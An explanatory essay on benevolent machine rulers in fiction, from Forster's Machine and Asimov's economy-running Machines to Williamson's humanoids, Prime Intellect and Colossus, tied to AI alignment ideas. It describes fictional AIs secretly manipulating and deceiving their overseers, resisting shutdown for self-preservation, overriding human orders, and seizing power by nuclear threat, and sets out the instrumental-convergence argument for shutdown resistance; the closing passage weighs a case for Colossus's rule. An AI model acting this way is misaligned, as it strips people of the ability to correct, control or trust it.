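# Benevolent machine rulers in fiction and what they reveal about sovereign AI

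## What is a benevolent machine ruler, and what can a story about one show?

For more than a century, novelists, film-makers and game designers have imagined machines that govern people for their own good. An early example is the English novelist E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". Vashti, who lectures on music, lives alone in a small six-sided room deep underground. The Machine, a system that spans the world, brings her food, a hot bath, a book or the face of a friend at the press of a button. She rarely leaves and does not want to. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface of the Earth without a permit, and the Machine's repair equipment drags him back. He now faces Homelessness, the penalty of expulsion to the surface, where the air is supposed to kill. Vashti is ashamed of him. People credit the Machine with everything they have, and before the story ends they pray to it.

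A benevolent machine ruler is a fictional artificial intelligence that holds decisive power over a society and aims, or claims to aim, to benefit its people. The definition includes claimed benevolence because some of these rulers insist they are kind while the reader has reason to doubt it. Forster's Machine is a borderline case. It houses and feeds everyone, and nobody may go outside without a permit, but a human Central Committee still issues decrees in its name, and Forster never settles whether it has a mind, whereas most of its successors clearly have one.

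Many of those successors are also superintelligences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't specify what such an intellect would want. Bostrom's later argument about the dangers rests on the orthogonality thesis, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) summarises as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. A separate word, alignment, is therefore needed for the match between what an AI pursues and what it ought to pursue, and also for the work of producing that match. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI safety ideas, describes this work as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". The transition is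 the period in which people build an AI, come to judge it trustworthy and see it gain power over them. Forster's story begins long after the transition, as such stories very often do.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom also supplied the usual terms for how an advanced AI relates to human instructions. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, possibly very long-range objectives without waiting for instructions.

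Fiction has examples of each. Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, is an oracle. Its builders ask for the answer to life, the universe and everything, and it gives them a number after seven and a half million years. Robby the Robot in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) is a genie. When a ship's cook asks him for bourbon, he makes sixty gallons. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is a sovereign, because it starts issuing orders to the governments that built it.

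Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that two scales underlie these categories: how far the machine acts on its own preferences, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. The two tend to trade off, since a machine that people direct closely has less need to direct itself. She also pointed out that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, since an AI that did an office job on its own initiative and never took over anything would qualify. A sovereign AI acts on the world by its own judgment in pursuit of broad, long-term goals, without waiting for orders. A benevolent machine ruler is usually a sovereign AI that has also acquired decisive power.

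The boundaries between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not sharp. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is a fine one, and that each kind of system could more or less imitate the others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that an oracle, a question-answering system, is already an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its text answers are actions. Isaac Asimov's Machines fit that description. Formally they only advise on running the world economy, but once everyone acts on their advice, they are in effect governing. Bostrom worried that an oracle with a hidden agenda might shade its answers to steer the people who asked. One remedy he considered was to build several oracles on different code and compare their answers.

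Safety writers mostly think a genie is a better first project than a sovereign. An Arbital article gives several reasons: a genie can stop and ask when an order is ambiguous, its tasks end, its builders can limit its powers to what those tasks require, and they need only describe a safe way of doing one job, whereas a sovereign needs something like a complete account of what is good. Even so, the article describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One argument for a sovereign is that a genie tempts its masters for as long as they use it, while a sovereign tempts them chiefly during development, before they hold any special power. *Moral hazards in AGI development*, another Arbital article, gives this as a reason to want a sovereign eventually, though not as the first such machine anyone builds. Appointing overseers does not obviously help, since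 somebody would then have to worry about the overseers. Several of the novels rest on much the same distrust of people in power, with machines taking over because humans had governed so badly.

Bostrom uses "sovereign" for the machine itself, but since the early 2020s "sovereign AI" has also been used in politics and business to mean a country's own AI industry, with the state as the sovereign and the AI as its property. The British government set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 to build domestic AI capabilities, and the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes it as a government fund chaired by a venture capitalist. Over 60 countries have published national AI strategies, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

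### What a story can be evidence for

People who talk about advanced AI constantly cite these stories, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks they should stop. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 note in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* that he used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. Fictional evidence means a story's events treated as observations of how the world works. Yudkowsky made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

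Yudkowsky objects partly that storytellers choose events for their interest rather than their probability. He borrows an example from Bostrom: hardly any film shows humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, however probable that may be, because it would be dull to watch. Correcting for these known biases still wouldn't justify inferring the future from fiction, because an author has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship, carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

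Bayes' rule gives a compact version of the point. For any claim about the world,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(story exists | claim true) ÷ P(story exists | claim false).

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti's civilisation depends wholly on the Machine and collapses when it breaks down. Forster had no such civilisation to observe in 1909, so he was about as likely to write this ending if such civilisations last as if they collapse. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the story hardly changes the odds that a civilisation wholly dependent on machines would collapse.

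Yudkowsky places the damage earlier, when a story determines which possibility people discuss at all. He calls the human-farming future of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", meaning that it would take roughly a hundred yes-or-no answers to single it out from all the other possible futures. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Starting from odds of about 1 to 2^100, 98 bits bring the idea up to about 1 to 4, where it deserves a hearing, and ten more make it 256 to 1 in favour. Nearly all of the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing, and someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. He says that people don't believe the film but still treat it as a historical case, as though it had happened on another planet.

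He does allow that a story is some evidence of what its author thought. He once caught himself defending the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as if the man were real, and concluded that he should instead consider Vinge's choice to write him that way. As evidence of Vinge's views, that choice deserves whatever weight Vinge's forecasts deserve.

The best-known reply accepts nearly all of this. Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) distinguishes evidence from insight. An ideal reasoner would get nothing from a novel because it would already have worked out every consequence of what it knew, but people have not done this, so a story can show them a possibility or connection they could have seen but missed. One commenter on the post compared fiction to thought experiments in physics, which show what a theory implies even though nobody carries them out. Another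 objected that careful analysis would do the job better, and that in a sane world nobody would depend on entertainers for it. This seems right, but analysts invent scenarios too. Misaki Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026) sorts possible futures with superintelligence by their form of government and calls all of them thought experiments that nobody can test empirically. Wei Dai leaves open how a reader can tell a real insight from a distraction.

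Stories can also test a value judgment. The author's control over the outcome, a defect for other purposes, is an advantage here. The author can stipulate that the machine rules well, which helps show whether someone objects to machine rule itself or only to machine rule that goes wrong.

"The Machine Stops" can serve all of these uses. It is almost useless as a forecast of collapse, for the reason just given, but fairly useful for exposing an assumption. Anyone who expects people to step in when an automated system fails is assuming that somebody will still understand the system. In Forster's world each technician knows only his own part, so when the Mending Apparatus, the machinery that repairs the Machine, breaks down, nobody can fix it. Whether real institutions would lose their knowledge in this way is a factual question that no story can answer, but a reader now knows to ask it. Using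 the story as a test of values requires changing the plot. Suppose the Mending Apparatus never failed and Vashti's descendants lived in comfort for ever. Kuno's main complaint, that he sees only an image of his mother and wants to meet her in person, would still stand. A reader who still sides with him objects to something other than the risk of breakdown. Even then the test is imperfect, because Forster gives Vashti a face as white as a fungus, which may turn readers against her way of life whatever their values.

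In fiction, a narrator can also establish that a machine ruler is good. Neal Shusterman's novel *Thunderhead* (2018) includes the private reflections of the AI that governs its future Earth, so readers can see that it means well. Inspectors of a real machine must infer its aims from its outputs, how it behaves in tests and whatever they can decode of its internal workings. Asking the machine to describe its plans in advance is only a partial help at best. Grace observes that a machine which has misunderstood human values without realizing it will not know which details of the plan to point out. In the discussion beneath Arbital's article, one contributor included this problem of verification when judging it more likely than not that a sovereign would be a lot harder than a cautious genie "to build (and know that you've built)".

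### From philosopher-kings to computers

The idea of handing power to whoever knows best is much older than the computer. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato argued that cities' troubles would not end until philosophers ruled them. He also described how to produce good rulers. They study mathematics and philosophy for years, serve a long apprenticeship in practical posts, take power only at about fifty and may own no private property. Inoue classifies a single all-powerful AI by Aristotle's two tests, how many rule and for whose benefit. If alignment succeeds, the result is "Philosopher King, Monarchy", and if it fails, the result is tyranny. In this classification, the single condition that alignment succeeds replaces all the training Plato described.

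H. G. Wells adapted Plato's scheme to the industrial age. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), a disciplined order of volunteers called samurai governs a world state. Forster later described "The Machine Stops" as a reaction to one of Wells's early heavens. In Forster's story, only committees remain of the wise governors, and the machine rules in their place. After the Second World War, once electronic computers existed, writers gave the machine a mind. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in 1947 and Asimov's story of the Machines in 1950. *Colossus* followed in the 1960s, and in 1987 Iain M. Banks began publishing his novels of the Culture, a civilisation in the care of vast artificial Minds.

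### Five questions for any fictional ruler

These rulers differ so much in temperament and setting that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each, starting with Forster's Machine.

1. What does it pursue? A ruler may seek its subjects' happiness, their safety or their obedience, and the differences show when these come apart. The Machine provides comfort, and Forster never says whether it wants anything.
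2. How did it come to pursue that? This is the alignment question, and an author is free to leave it out. Forster mentions only that people built the Machine and forgot that they had.
3. How did it gain power? Some rulers seize it and some receive it by consent. Vashti's ancestors gave it up gradually, one convenience at a time, and no one ever took a decision to be ruled.
4. Who can correct it? A ruler that nobody can correct is a danger even while it behaves well, or so philosophers who write about domination (subjection to a power that could interfere at will) would argue. Vashti can complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee.
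5. What is left for people to decide? In Vashti's world they choose their lectures, their music and their friends. They have no say over where they live, whether they may have a child or whether they may go outside.

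## What happens when machines must protect people from all harm?

Where Forster left his Machine's aims vague, Isaac Asimov, the American biochemist and science-fiction writer, gave his robots fixed priorities, the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor may it stand by and let one come to harm.
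2. A robot must obey human orders, except orders that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as doing so breaks neither of the other two Laws.

In practice, Asimov's Laws act like pressures of different strengths. The robot in "Runaround" is casually ordered to fetch selenium on Mercury but strongly averse to the danger around the selenium pool, so it runs in circles at the distance where the order and the aversion balance. Asimov meant the First Law to give people no reason to fear robots, but applying it takes a lot of judgment. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, gave Deseret News the example of a robot that sees someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier and has to work out whether that person is an enemy or a medic.

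The second half of the First Law, which forbids robots to let humans come to harm through inaction, causes most of the trouble described below. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers at a research base accept short exposures to mild radiation as part of their work, but their robots keep dragging them out of it. The manufacturer therefore builds a few robots without the clause about inaction. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is appalled because the change makes the robots dangerous. One of them could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to.

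### The Machines that ran the economy

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov applies the First Law to government. By 2052 four enormous calculating Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy. They count as robots because the First Law binds them. Nobody forces people to follow the Machines' directions, but everyone considers it wise to. Famine, unemployment and war have ended.

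Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small errors. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in Tientsin is laying people off. Waste in the Eastern Region is still under a tenth of one percent of turnover, but it was closer to a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. These errors matter little in themselves, but they frighten Byerley because the Machines aren't supposed to make mistakes, and the Machines are the reason there are no wars.

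Byerley works through the possible explanations. The manufacturer's research director says a fault in the Machines is impossible, but admits that no human could check, because engineers designed them in ten steps, each time using one artificial brain to design a more complicated one. When Byerley gives a Machine the steel figures and asks what went wrong, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation". Bad data can't be the cause either, since the Machines reject any figure that conflicts with everything else they know, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa.

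Byerley then notices that three setbacks all involve members of the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who dislike taking instructions from Machines. Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant failed when a more efficient competitor opened in the same city, and the Machine never warned him to modernise. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, lost his position after a cave-in. A mining company at Almaden, in Spain, has to sell its mercury mines. Five directors of World Steel also belong to the Society. Byerley concludes that the members are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and make every applicant for an executive or technical post swear that they don't belong to it.

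Calvin tells him it won't work, because nobody can really disobey a Machine. It learns how far a given executive tends to depart from its advice and adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. She concludes that the errors must be deliberate. Because the Machines serve all of humanity, the First Law forbids them to harm humanity rather than any one person. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines would disrupt the economy more than anything else. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves, so they are easing their enemies out of positions of influence while hurting each of them as little as possible. Vrasayana, for example, now works as an engineer in the plant that outcompeted his.

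Calvin's argument nearly reverses the order of the Three Laws. Self-preservation, which the Laws rank last, comes first because humanity needs the Machines. The Machines also no longer have to obey. Calvin predicts that if the head of the world government tries to ban the Society, the Machines will obstruct him at every step.

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she agrees, but she thinks a guess based on a lifetime with robots is worth relying on. Both their theories predict that members of the Society will do badly, so those losses don't show which theory is right. The best evidence for Calvin's is Villafranca's complaint that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it gave a different answer when his superiors checked, because Byerley's theory implies that he is lying. Calvin also counts the Machine's refusal to explain itself as support, reasoning that the truth would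 hurt people's pride and a Machine may not make people unhappy. This is weaker evidence, because a theory that treats silence as confirmation is very hard to refute.

### Adding up the harm

Asimov gives no figures for the trade the Machines are making, but he does give the Earth's population, 3.3 billion, which is enough to show how such a trade works. Suppose that losing the Machines would cost each person one unit of welfare, and that demoting some members of the Society lowers the chance of this by one in a million. The expected benefit is

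3,300,000,000 people × 1 unit × 1/1,000,000 = 3,300 units.

By this calculation, the Machines should go ahead whenever the people they demote lose less than 3,300 units in total. If losing a factory is a hundred times worse than what an average person would suffer without the Machines, the benefit justifies thirty-three cases like Vrasayana's.

The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-a-million probability. Nobody in the story could distinguish it from one in a billion, which would reduce the benefit to 3.3 units and mean that Vrasayana should have kept his factory. Only the Machines can estimate the probability, and in doing so they are estimating how badly the world needs them. Their estimate may be honest, but no one could detect a dishonest one.

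The sum also leaves out who bears the loss. One unit taken from each of 3,300 people counts the same as 3,300 units taken from one person. Calvin says a Machine never harms anyone more than minimally, but that is a separate rule that doesn't follow from adding up gains and losses. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar, well-known complaint about utilitarianism, that it fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. The problem matters more as the stakes rise. If the alternative to the Machines is atomic war, a loss of a thousand units each might be a fairer guess, and the benefit becomes 3.3 million units, which could easily justify killing people.

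A defender of the Machines can point out that governments also accept harm to some people to benefit others. They build roads on which some people will certainly die, and they quarantine the healthy along with the sick. But officials usually have to publish their reasons, and people who think the figures are wrong can challenge them or vote the officials out. The Machines keep even the existence of the calculation secret. They also act against people for harm they may do later, as another Asimov computer, Multivac, does when it predicts crimes.

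### The Zeroth Law

Asimov returned to the idea thirty-five years later in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The robot Daneel Olivaw concludes that a further law, which he calls the Zeroth Law, must rank above the First: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. This is almost word for word the rule that Calvin attributed to the Machines, but the robots in the novel can't apply it nearly as confidently as the Machines did.

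Daneel's companion Giskard, a robot who can read and adjust human minds, discovers a plot to make the Earth's crust radioactive. He could prevent it, but he lets a slow version go ahead, over about a century and a half, because he thinks that people forced to leave a dying planet will settle the galaxy and that humanity will be better off for it. His brain then fails because he can't be sure that the benefit to humanity, a forecast about thousands of years of history, outweighs the definite injury to the people of Earth, or even that it exists.

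In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel explains that a robot can estimate an injury to a human being, who is a concrete object, but that humanity is an abstraction. The same problem appears in the 1950 story, where Calvin suggests to Byerley that people might be happiest in a farming society with a smaller population, under a system of castes, or in complete anarchy. She doesn't know which, but she is confident that the Machines do. Asimov stipulated in that story that a big enough calculator could work out what is good for humanity. He later removed the stipulation, and his robot broke down. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) he introduced a new one, psychohistory, an imaginary science that predicts the behaviour of whole populations. Daneel encourages a mathematician to develop it because he cannot use his own law without something like it.

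### Did Asimov approve of the Machines?

When Calvin finishes, Byerley says "How horrible!" and she answers "Perhaps how wonderful!" Readers have long disagreed about which of them speaks for the author.

LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a study guide, treats the ending as a case for machine rule, provided that the people who program the machines mean well. A fair amount supports this reading. Calvin gets the last word, and the world is at peace. In "Evidence", the story before this one, she says that a robot would make the best possible civil executive because the Laws would leave it incapable of tyranny or corruption. Googe (2017) argues in a master's thesis that Asimov still believed, even after the horrors of the Second World War, that technology could help humanity and prevent conflict. Byerley's remedy, which he admits would sacrifice some civil liberties, is much harsher than anything the Machines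 have done.

On the other reading, the story leaves the matter open. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a page on a teaching site, describes an unresolved tension between anxiety about losing control and the idea that people never had any. Calvin holds the second view, telling Byerley that humanity is losing nothing because it has always been at the mercy of the climate, the economy and war. This isn't a strong argument, since the Machines, unlike the climate, remove people from their jobs for objecting to them. Calvin isn't neutral either, as she says in "Evidence" that she likes robots considerably better than people. In the same story, Asimov strongly hints that Byerley, who finds the Machines horrible, is himself a robot passing for human.

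The 1950 story probably favours Calvin, but Asimov doesn't seem to have stayed convinced. In *The End of Eternity* (1955), an organisation of human time travellers edits history to spare people suffering, and as a result humanity never reaches the stars and eventually dies out. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the Machines have retired themselves because they decided that they were a crutch, and therefore a harm under the First Law. They had protected their position under the same Law in the 1950 story, but their view of what counted as harm had changed.

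### The same inference, enforced in the open

The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and several characters from Asimov's book, but gives Calvin's inference to a villain. VIKI, the robot company's central computer, reasons that people wage wars and poison the planet, so it must protect them from themselves. It uses the company's newest robots to enforce a curfew and attack those who resist. Some older models still apply the First Law to whoever is in front of them and try to shield people from the new robots, which tear the older ones apart.

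VIKI and the Machines both move from protecting people to protecting humanity, and both accept harm to individuals to do so. They behave differently because they count different things as harm. The Machines include unhappiness and wounded pride, so they have to rule gently and in secret. VIKI seems to care only whether the species survives, and a curfew does no harm by that measure. But the Machines' gentle, secret rule is harder to resist. VIKI's subjects know what is happening to them, and a detective named Spooner and his allies manage to destroy it, while Byerley can't even find out for certain whether there is anything to resist.

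Spooner distrusts robots because of a smaller calculation that a passing robot made after a car crash. It put his chance of survival at 45% and a twelve-year-old girl's at 11%, so it pulled him from his sinking car and left her to drown in another. If every life counts equally and there was time for only one rescue, the robot was right. Spooner thinks any human would have tried to save the girl.

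### The humanoids

Jack Williamson's machines protect each person as thoroughly as they can, and they need no theory about humanity to do it. "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, which published Asimov's story of the Machines three years later. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival agency opens, staffed by sleek black humanoids from a distant planet. One central brain runs them all, and their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

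A humanoid arrives at Underhill's office and asks him to sign over all his property in exchange for its services. He says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It tells him sweetly that the Prime Directive makes this impossible, since people no longer need to care for themselves. One of his salesmen resigns because the salesman's new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. The bank stops lending. Driving home upset, Underhill runs a red light and is pursued by a humanoid helping the police. It explains, without punishing him, that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that soon every car will have a humanoid driver. It adds that police will be unnecessary once humanoids supervise everybody completely.

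Several of these steps are sensible. Cars do kill people, and a perfect driver would save many lives. But the reasoning has no stopping point, because every activity carries some risk and the Prime Directive gives no weight to the activity itself. The humanoids therefore always conclude that not doing something is better than doing it. This is paternalism, the overriding of a person's choices for that person's own good, with nothing weighed against safety.

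The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm, so people have no way left to escape their care. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, an article about a radio version of the story, describes the humanoids lobotomising people who won't accept that care. Sledge, the old man who lodges above Underhill's garage, invented the humanoids, hoping to protect people from their own destructiveness, and has spent his last years looking for a way to undo his invention. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. Underhill sees that the same will happen to him if he seems dissatisfied, so he tells the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy, and sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

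The humanoids do what Sledge's directive requires, but they are still badly misaligned because the directive left out nearly everything people want from their lives besides safety.

### Prime Intellect and the end of death

Sledge discovered his mistake after the humanoids had spread. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, a programmer named Lawrence tries to correct his own mistake at the last possible minute. Lawrence builds computers with the Three Laws at their core. At a demonstration, a reporter asks one of them whom it would save if Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer were drowning a quarter of a mile out. It would save the murderer because it would have a better chance of reaching him, though it would also consider the danger to others if he were likely to kill again. The robot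 that rescued Spooner applied much the same rule. Lawrence is proud of the answer, which he had never taught the machine.

Its successor, Prime Intellect, is far more capable. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, it refuses to appear on screen if Lawrence insists on going back on stage. When he orders it to appear, it replies that it cannot comply because the First Law outranks the Second. Lawrence finds this annoying but also rather wonderful. Prime Intellect then works out a new physics that lets it move matter at will, and announces that it will explore the neighbourhood.

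Lawrence opens the program that lets him edit Prime Intellect's concepts and belatedly begins to define harm. The gravest violation of the First Law, severity one, is causing someone's death. He adds two violations of severity two, altering a person's body without permission and reading a person's mind to predict behaviour, and the machine accepts both. His third rule would forbid using any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission, but Prime Intellect rejects it as contrary to the First Law. Lawrence eventually realizes the reason is a hospital less than two kilometres away. He could still go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, but he can't bring himself to do it.

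The rejected rule would have left people in charge of the world around them. A few hours earlier, following it might have harmed no one. But once a machine can save the patients down the road, some of them will die if it has to ask first, and the First Law forbids that. The rule about people's bodies may not protect them much either. If consent matters less than preventing death, the machine will act without it whenever a life is at stake, which is always the case for a machine that can prevent every death.

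Prime Intellect then abolishes death and moves humanity into an artificial world where it grants almost any wish. The machine saved the heroine, Caroline, when she was dying of cancer, and according to TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* she resents the rescue. She spends much of her endless life arranging to die violently, and the machine restores her each time. The Second Law, obedience, was the only one that gave people any say. In an author's note, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says that Lawrence did not know about later research on goal systems, which might have prevented what Williams calls the "Second Law lock-out".

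### What counts as harm

Fictional machine rulers would respond differently to a woman who wanted to climb a dangerous mountain alone. Asimov's Machines would probably let her, since one climber's death hardly disturbs the world economy, although they might cause her to lose her job if she ran a steel company and belonged to the Society for Humanity. VIKI would keep her indoors with everyone else. The humanoids would stop her from leaving, and if she kept objecting, they would operate on her until she no longer minded. Prime Intellect would let her climb and restore her unharmed after she fell, but this would remove the danger, which may have been part of what she wanted.

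These rulers disagree because their authors gave them different lists of harms. The Machines mainly guard against economic disruption, followed closely by unhappiness. VIKI guards against threats to the species, the humanoids against any physical danger or distress, and Prime Intellect against death above all. None of them lets the loss of a person's own decisions outweigh the other harms. The obvious fix is to add that loss to the list and give it serious weight.

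Counting the loss of freedom as a harm would help, but the machine would then have to weigh choices against lives. Somebody would have to decide how many people must be free to drive their own cars to justify one more death on the roads. Because Asimov's First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, the machine would have to prevent people from taking freedom away from each other. It would have to inspect families, employers and churches, which would make it more intrusive than Asimov's Machines were in managing the economy.

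The other repair, which the engineers tried in "Little Lost Robot", is to delete the clause about inaction and require only that the machine not injure anyone itself. Calvin objected that such a robot could let a falling weight kill someone, and her objection still applies. A machine built that way would leave the climber alone, but it would also let the patients in the hospital near Lawrence's laboratory die.

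## Can a machine that rules by threat be benevolent?

Colossus, the defence computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, keeps its power by killing people and telling everyone else why, whereas Asimov's Machines only moved a few opponents into other jobs. Joseph Sargent filmed the book in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In both versions, people build a machine to prevent nuclear war, and it does so by taking over the world's nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. It also promises peace and plenty, and expects people to be grateful eventually.

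### How Colossus takes power

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, Charles Forbin tells the President of the United States of North America that Colossus, the computer he designed, is ready. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains and is built to control the country's nuclear missiles. Forbin has misgivings. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts that when an equally worried colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that non-scientists should have to read it. The President has no such doubts and is glad to be rid of the responsibility. He permanently gives Colossus control of the missiles, and Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's assurance that "no human being can touch Colossus".

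The rest of the plot depends on the decision to build Colossus so that nobody can switch it off. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an analysis from a blog about technology in films, finds most of the plot believable but not that engineers would build such a machine. USC ICT's *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a tongue-in-cheek series from a research institute at the University of Southern California, explains the decision by comparing Colossus with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose higher functions an astronaut can shut down. HAL came from a space programme, whereas Colossus came from the military, which worried more about Soviet saboteurs than about the machine. Nuclear deterrence is another motive. If one person can switch off a system of retaliation, an enemy can hope to bribe or kill that person, so a system that nobody can stop is a more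 convincing threat.

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, called Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it. The request surprises Forbin, but he thinks it fits the computer's defence work. In the film, the President hopes the link will show him what the Soviet machine can do. Both governments agree. The computers begin with multiplication tables and within hours are exchanging scientific theories that no human can follow. The two leaders fear that military secrets are leaking and cut the link.

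This is the leaders' first serious attempt to control the machines, and they make it after giving them the missiles. Colossus and Guardian demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and the leaders give in. In the novel the computers then destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands. In the film Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. The Americans then announce that a test missile veered off course and self-destructed, and the Soviets blame a meteorite, so the public doesn't learn that two computers have begun giving orders.

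Forbin meets Guardian's designer in secret, and the two sides start disabling warheads during what appears to be routine maintenance. The machines order the designer's death. In the film, Soviet agents shoot him because Colossus will otherwise launch a missile at Moscow. Colossus has no body, so each execution depends on people deciding that obeying is the lesser evil. It keeps Forbin under constant surveillance, but he persuades it that he needs private nights with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who carries messages to the other plotters. In the film, some programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Colossus has them executed outside their workplace and names their replacements.

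Finally, Colossus addresses the world as the voice of World Control. It offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", as quoted in All The Tropes' *Colossus*. It has known about the sabotage for some time. In the film, it detonates two missiles where they stand, killing thousands, to teach people not to interfere. In the novel, it explodes a warhead that technicians tampered with, then destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. It also orders Forbin to build a larger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and, in the film, on Crete, where half a million people must leave their homes. When it tells Forbin that he will come to love it, he answers "Never!", but the novel ends with "Never?"

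### Why a machine built for peace would want power

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to want many of the same means. A machine told to solve a hard mathematical problem and a machine told to prevent war would both do better with more computing power and more control over their surroundings. Both would also do better if nobody could switch them off. In symbols, an agent that cares only about achieving a goal G has a reason to resist being switched off whenever

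P(G | it keeps running) > P(G | someone switches it off).

The inequality holds for almost any goal the agent is actively working towards, even if the agent doesn't fear death or love power. It holds for Colossus because a computer that is off can't intercept missiles or stop generals from launching them.

Most of what Colossus does follows from this. Guardian is both the greatest danger to its mission and the best source of extra intelligence, so Colossus wants the link and will fight to keep it. It wants the new computer because that would make it more capable. Sabotaging the warheads would remove its only means of enforcement, so it watches Forbin and kills the plotters. Sci-fi Interfaces lists the machine's self-improvement, its pursuit of weapons and its use of murder to control people as examples of the pattern, and criticizes Forbin's team for taking no precautions against any of them.

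The hypothesis fits other parts of the story less well. It doesn't predict that Colossus would promise to cure diseases, although a healthy population might be less inclined to revolt. It also implies only that a powerful machine has a reason to seize control, not that every such machine would behave like Colossus. A machine whose goal gave enough weight to human consent would have a stronger reason not to seize control.

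### Did Colossus follow its instructions?

Colossus may be doing exactly what people built it to do. In the film, it says that its makers wanted it to prevent war and that it has done so. Cynthia C. Scott accepts this account in a short piece for the magazine *Strange Horizons*. In her view, Colossus's objective includes absolute power, because humans cause wars and a machine that must guarantee peace has to control them. Instrumental convergence makes this reading much more plausible, because it explains the takeover without any change in the machine's purpose.

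Colossus may instead have misread its purpose, though it never appears confused. Dellinger describes its job as reacting to nuclear aggression against the United States of North America, and a machine that understood this would hardly destroy Los Angeles. Colossus acts as though its job were to abolish war everywhere by any means, and it doesn't seem to count its own missile strikes as war. But Forbin tells Colossus that he objects, so it knows he didn't want this. If it continues anyway, it is pursuing a goal its builders gave it by accident, not misunderstanding them.

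The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* gives a third view, that the machine "develops ambitions of its own". The best support comes after the war problem is solved, when Colossus could have stopped but instead announces a new age for humanity under its absolute rule and says that people will love it. Its earlier scientific work is weaker support, because better physics might be useful for defence.

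The film seems to favour the first reading, that Colossus followed its instructions, until the final broadcast, when the third, that it formed new goals, becomes more plausible. The difference would matter to anyone trying to build a safer Colossus, because each reading calls for a different safeguard. If Colossus followed its instructions, Forbin needed to write better ones. If it misread them, he needed some way to check its understanding before he gave it the missiles. If it formed new goals, good instructions and a successful check on the first day would not have been enough.

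### The case for its rule

Colossus does end war between nations. According to RetroZap's *Colossus*, the computer also promises in its broadcast to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. It adds that being dominated by a machine is not as bad as being dominated by humans, which is at least arguable for someone living under a brutal dictatorship.

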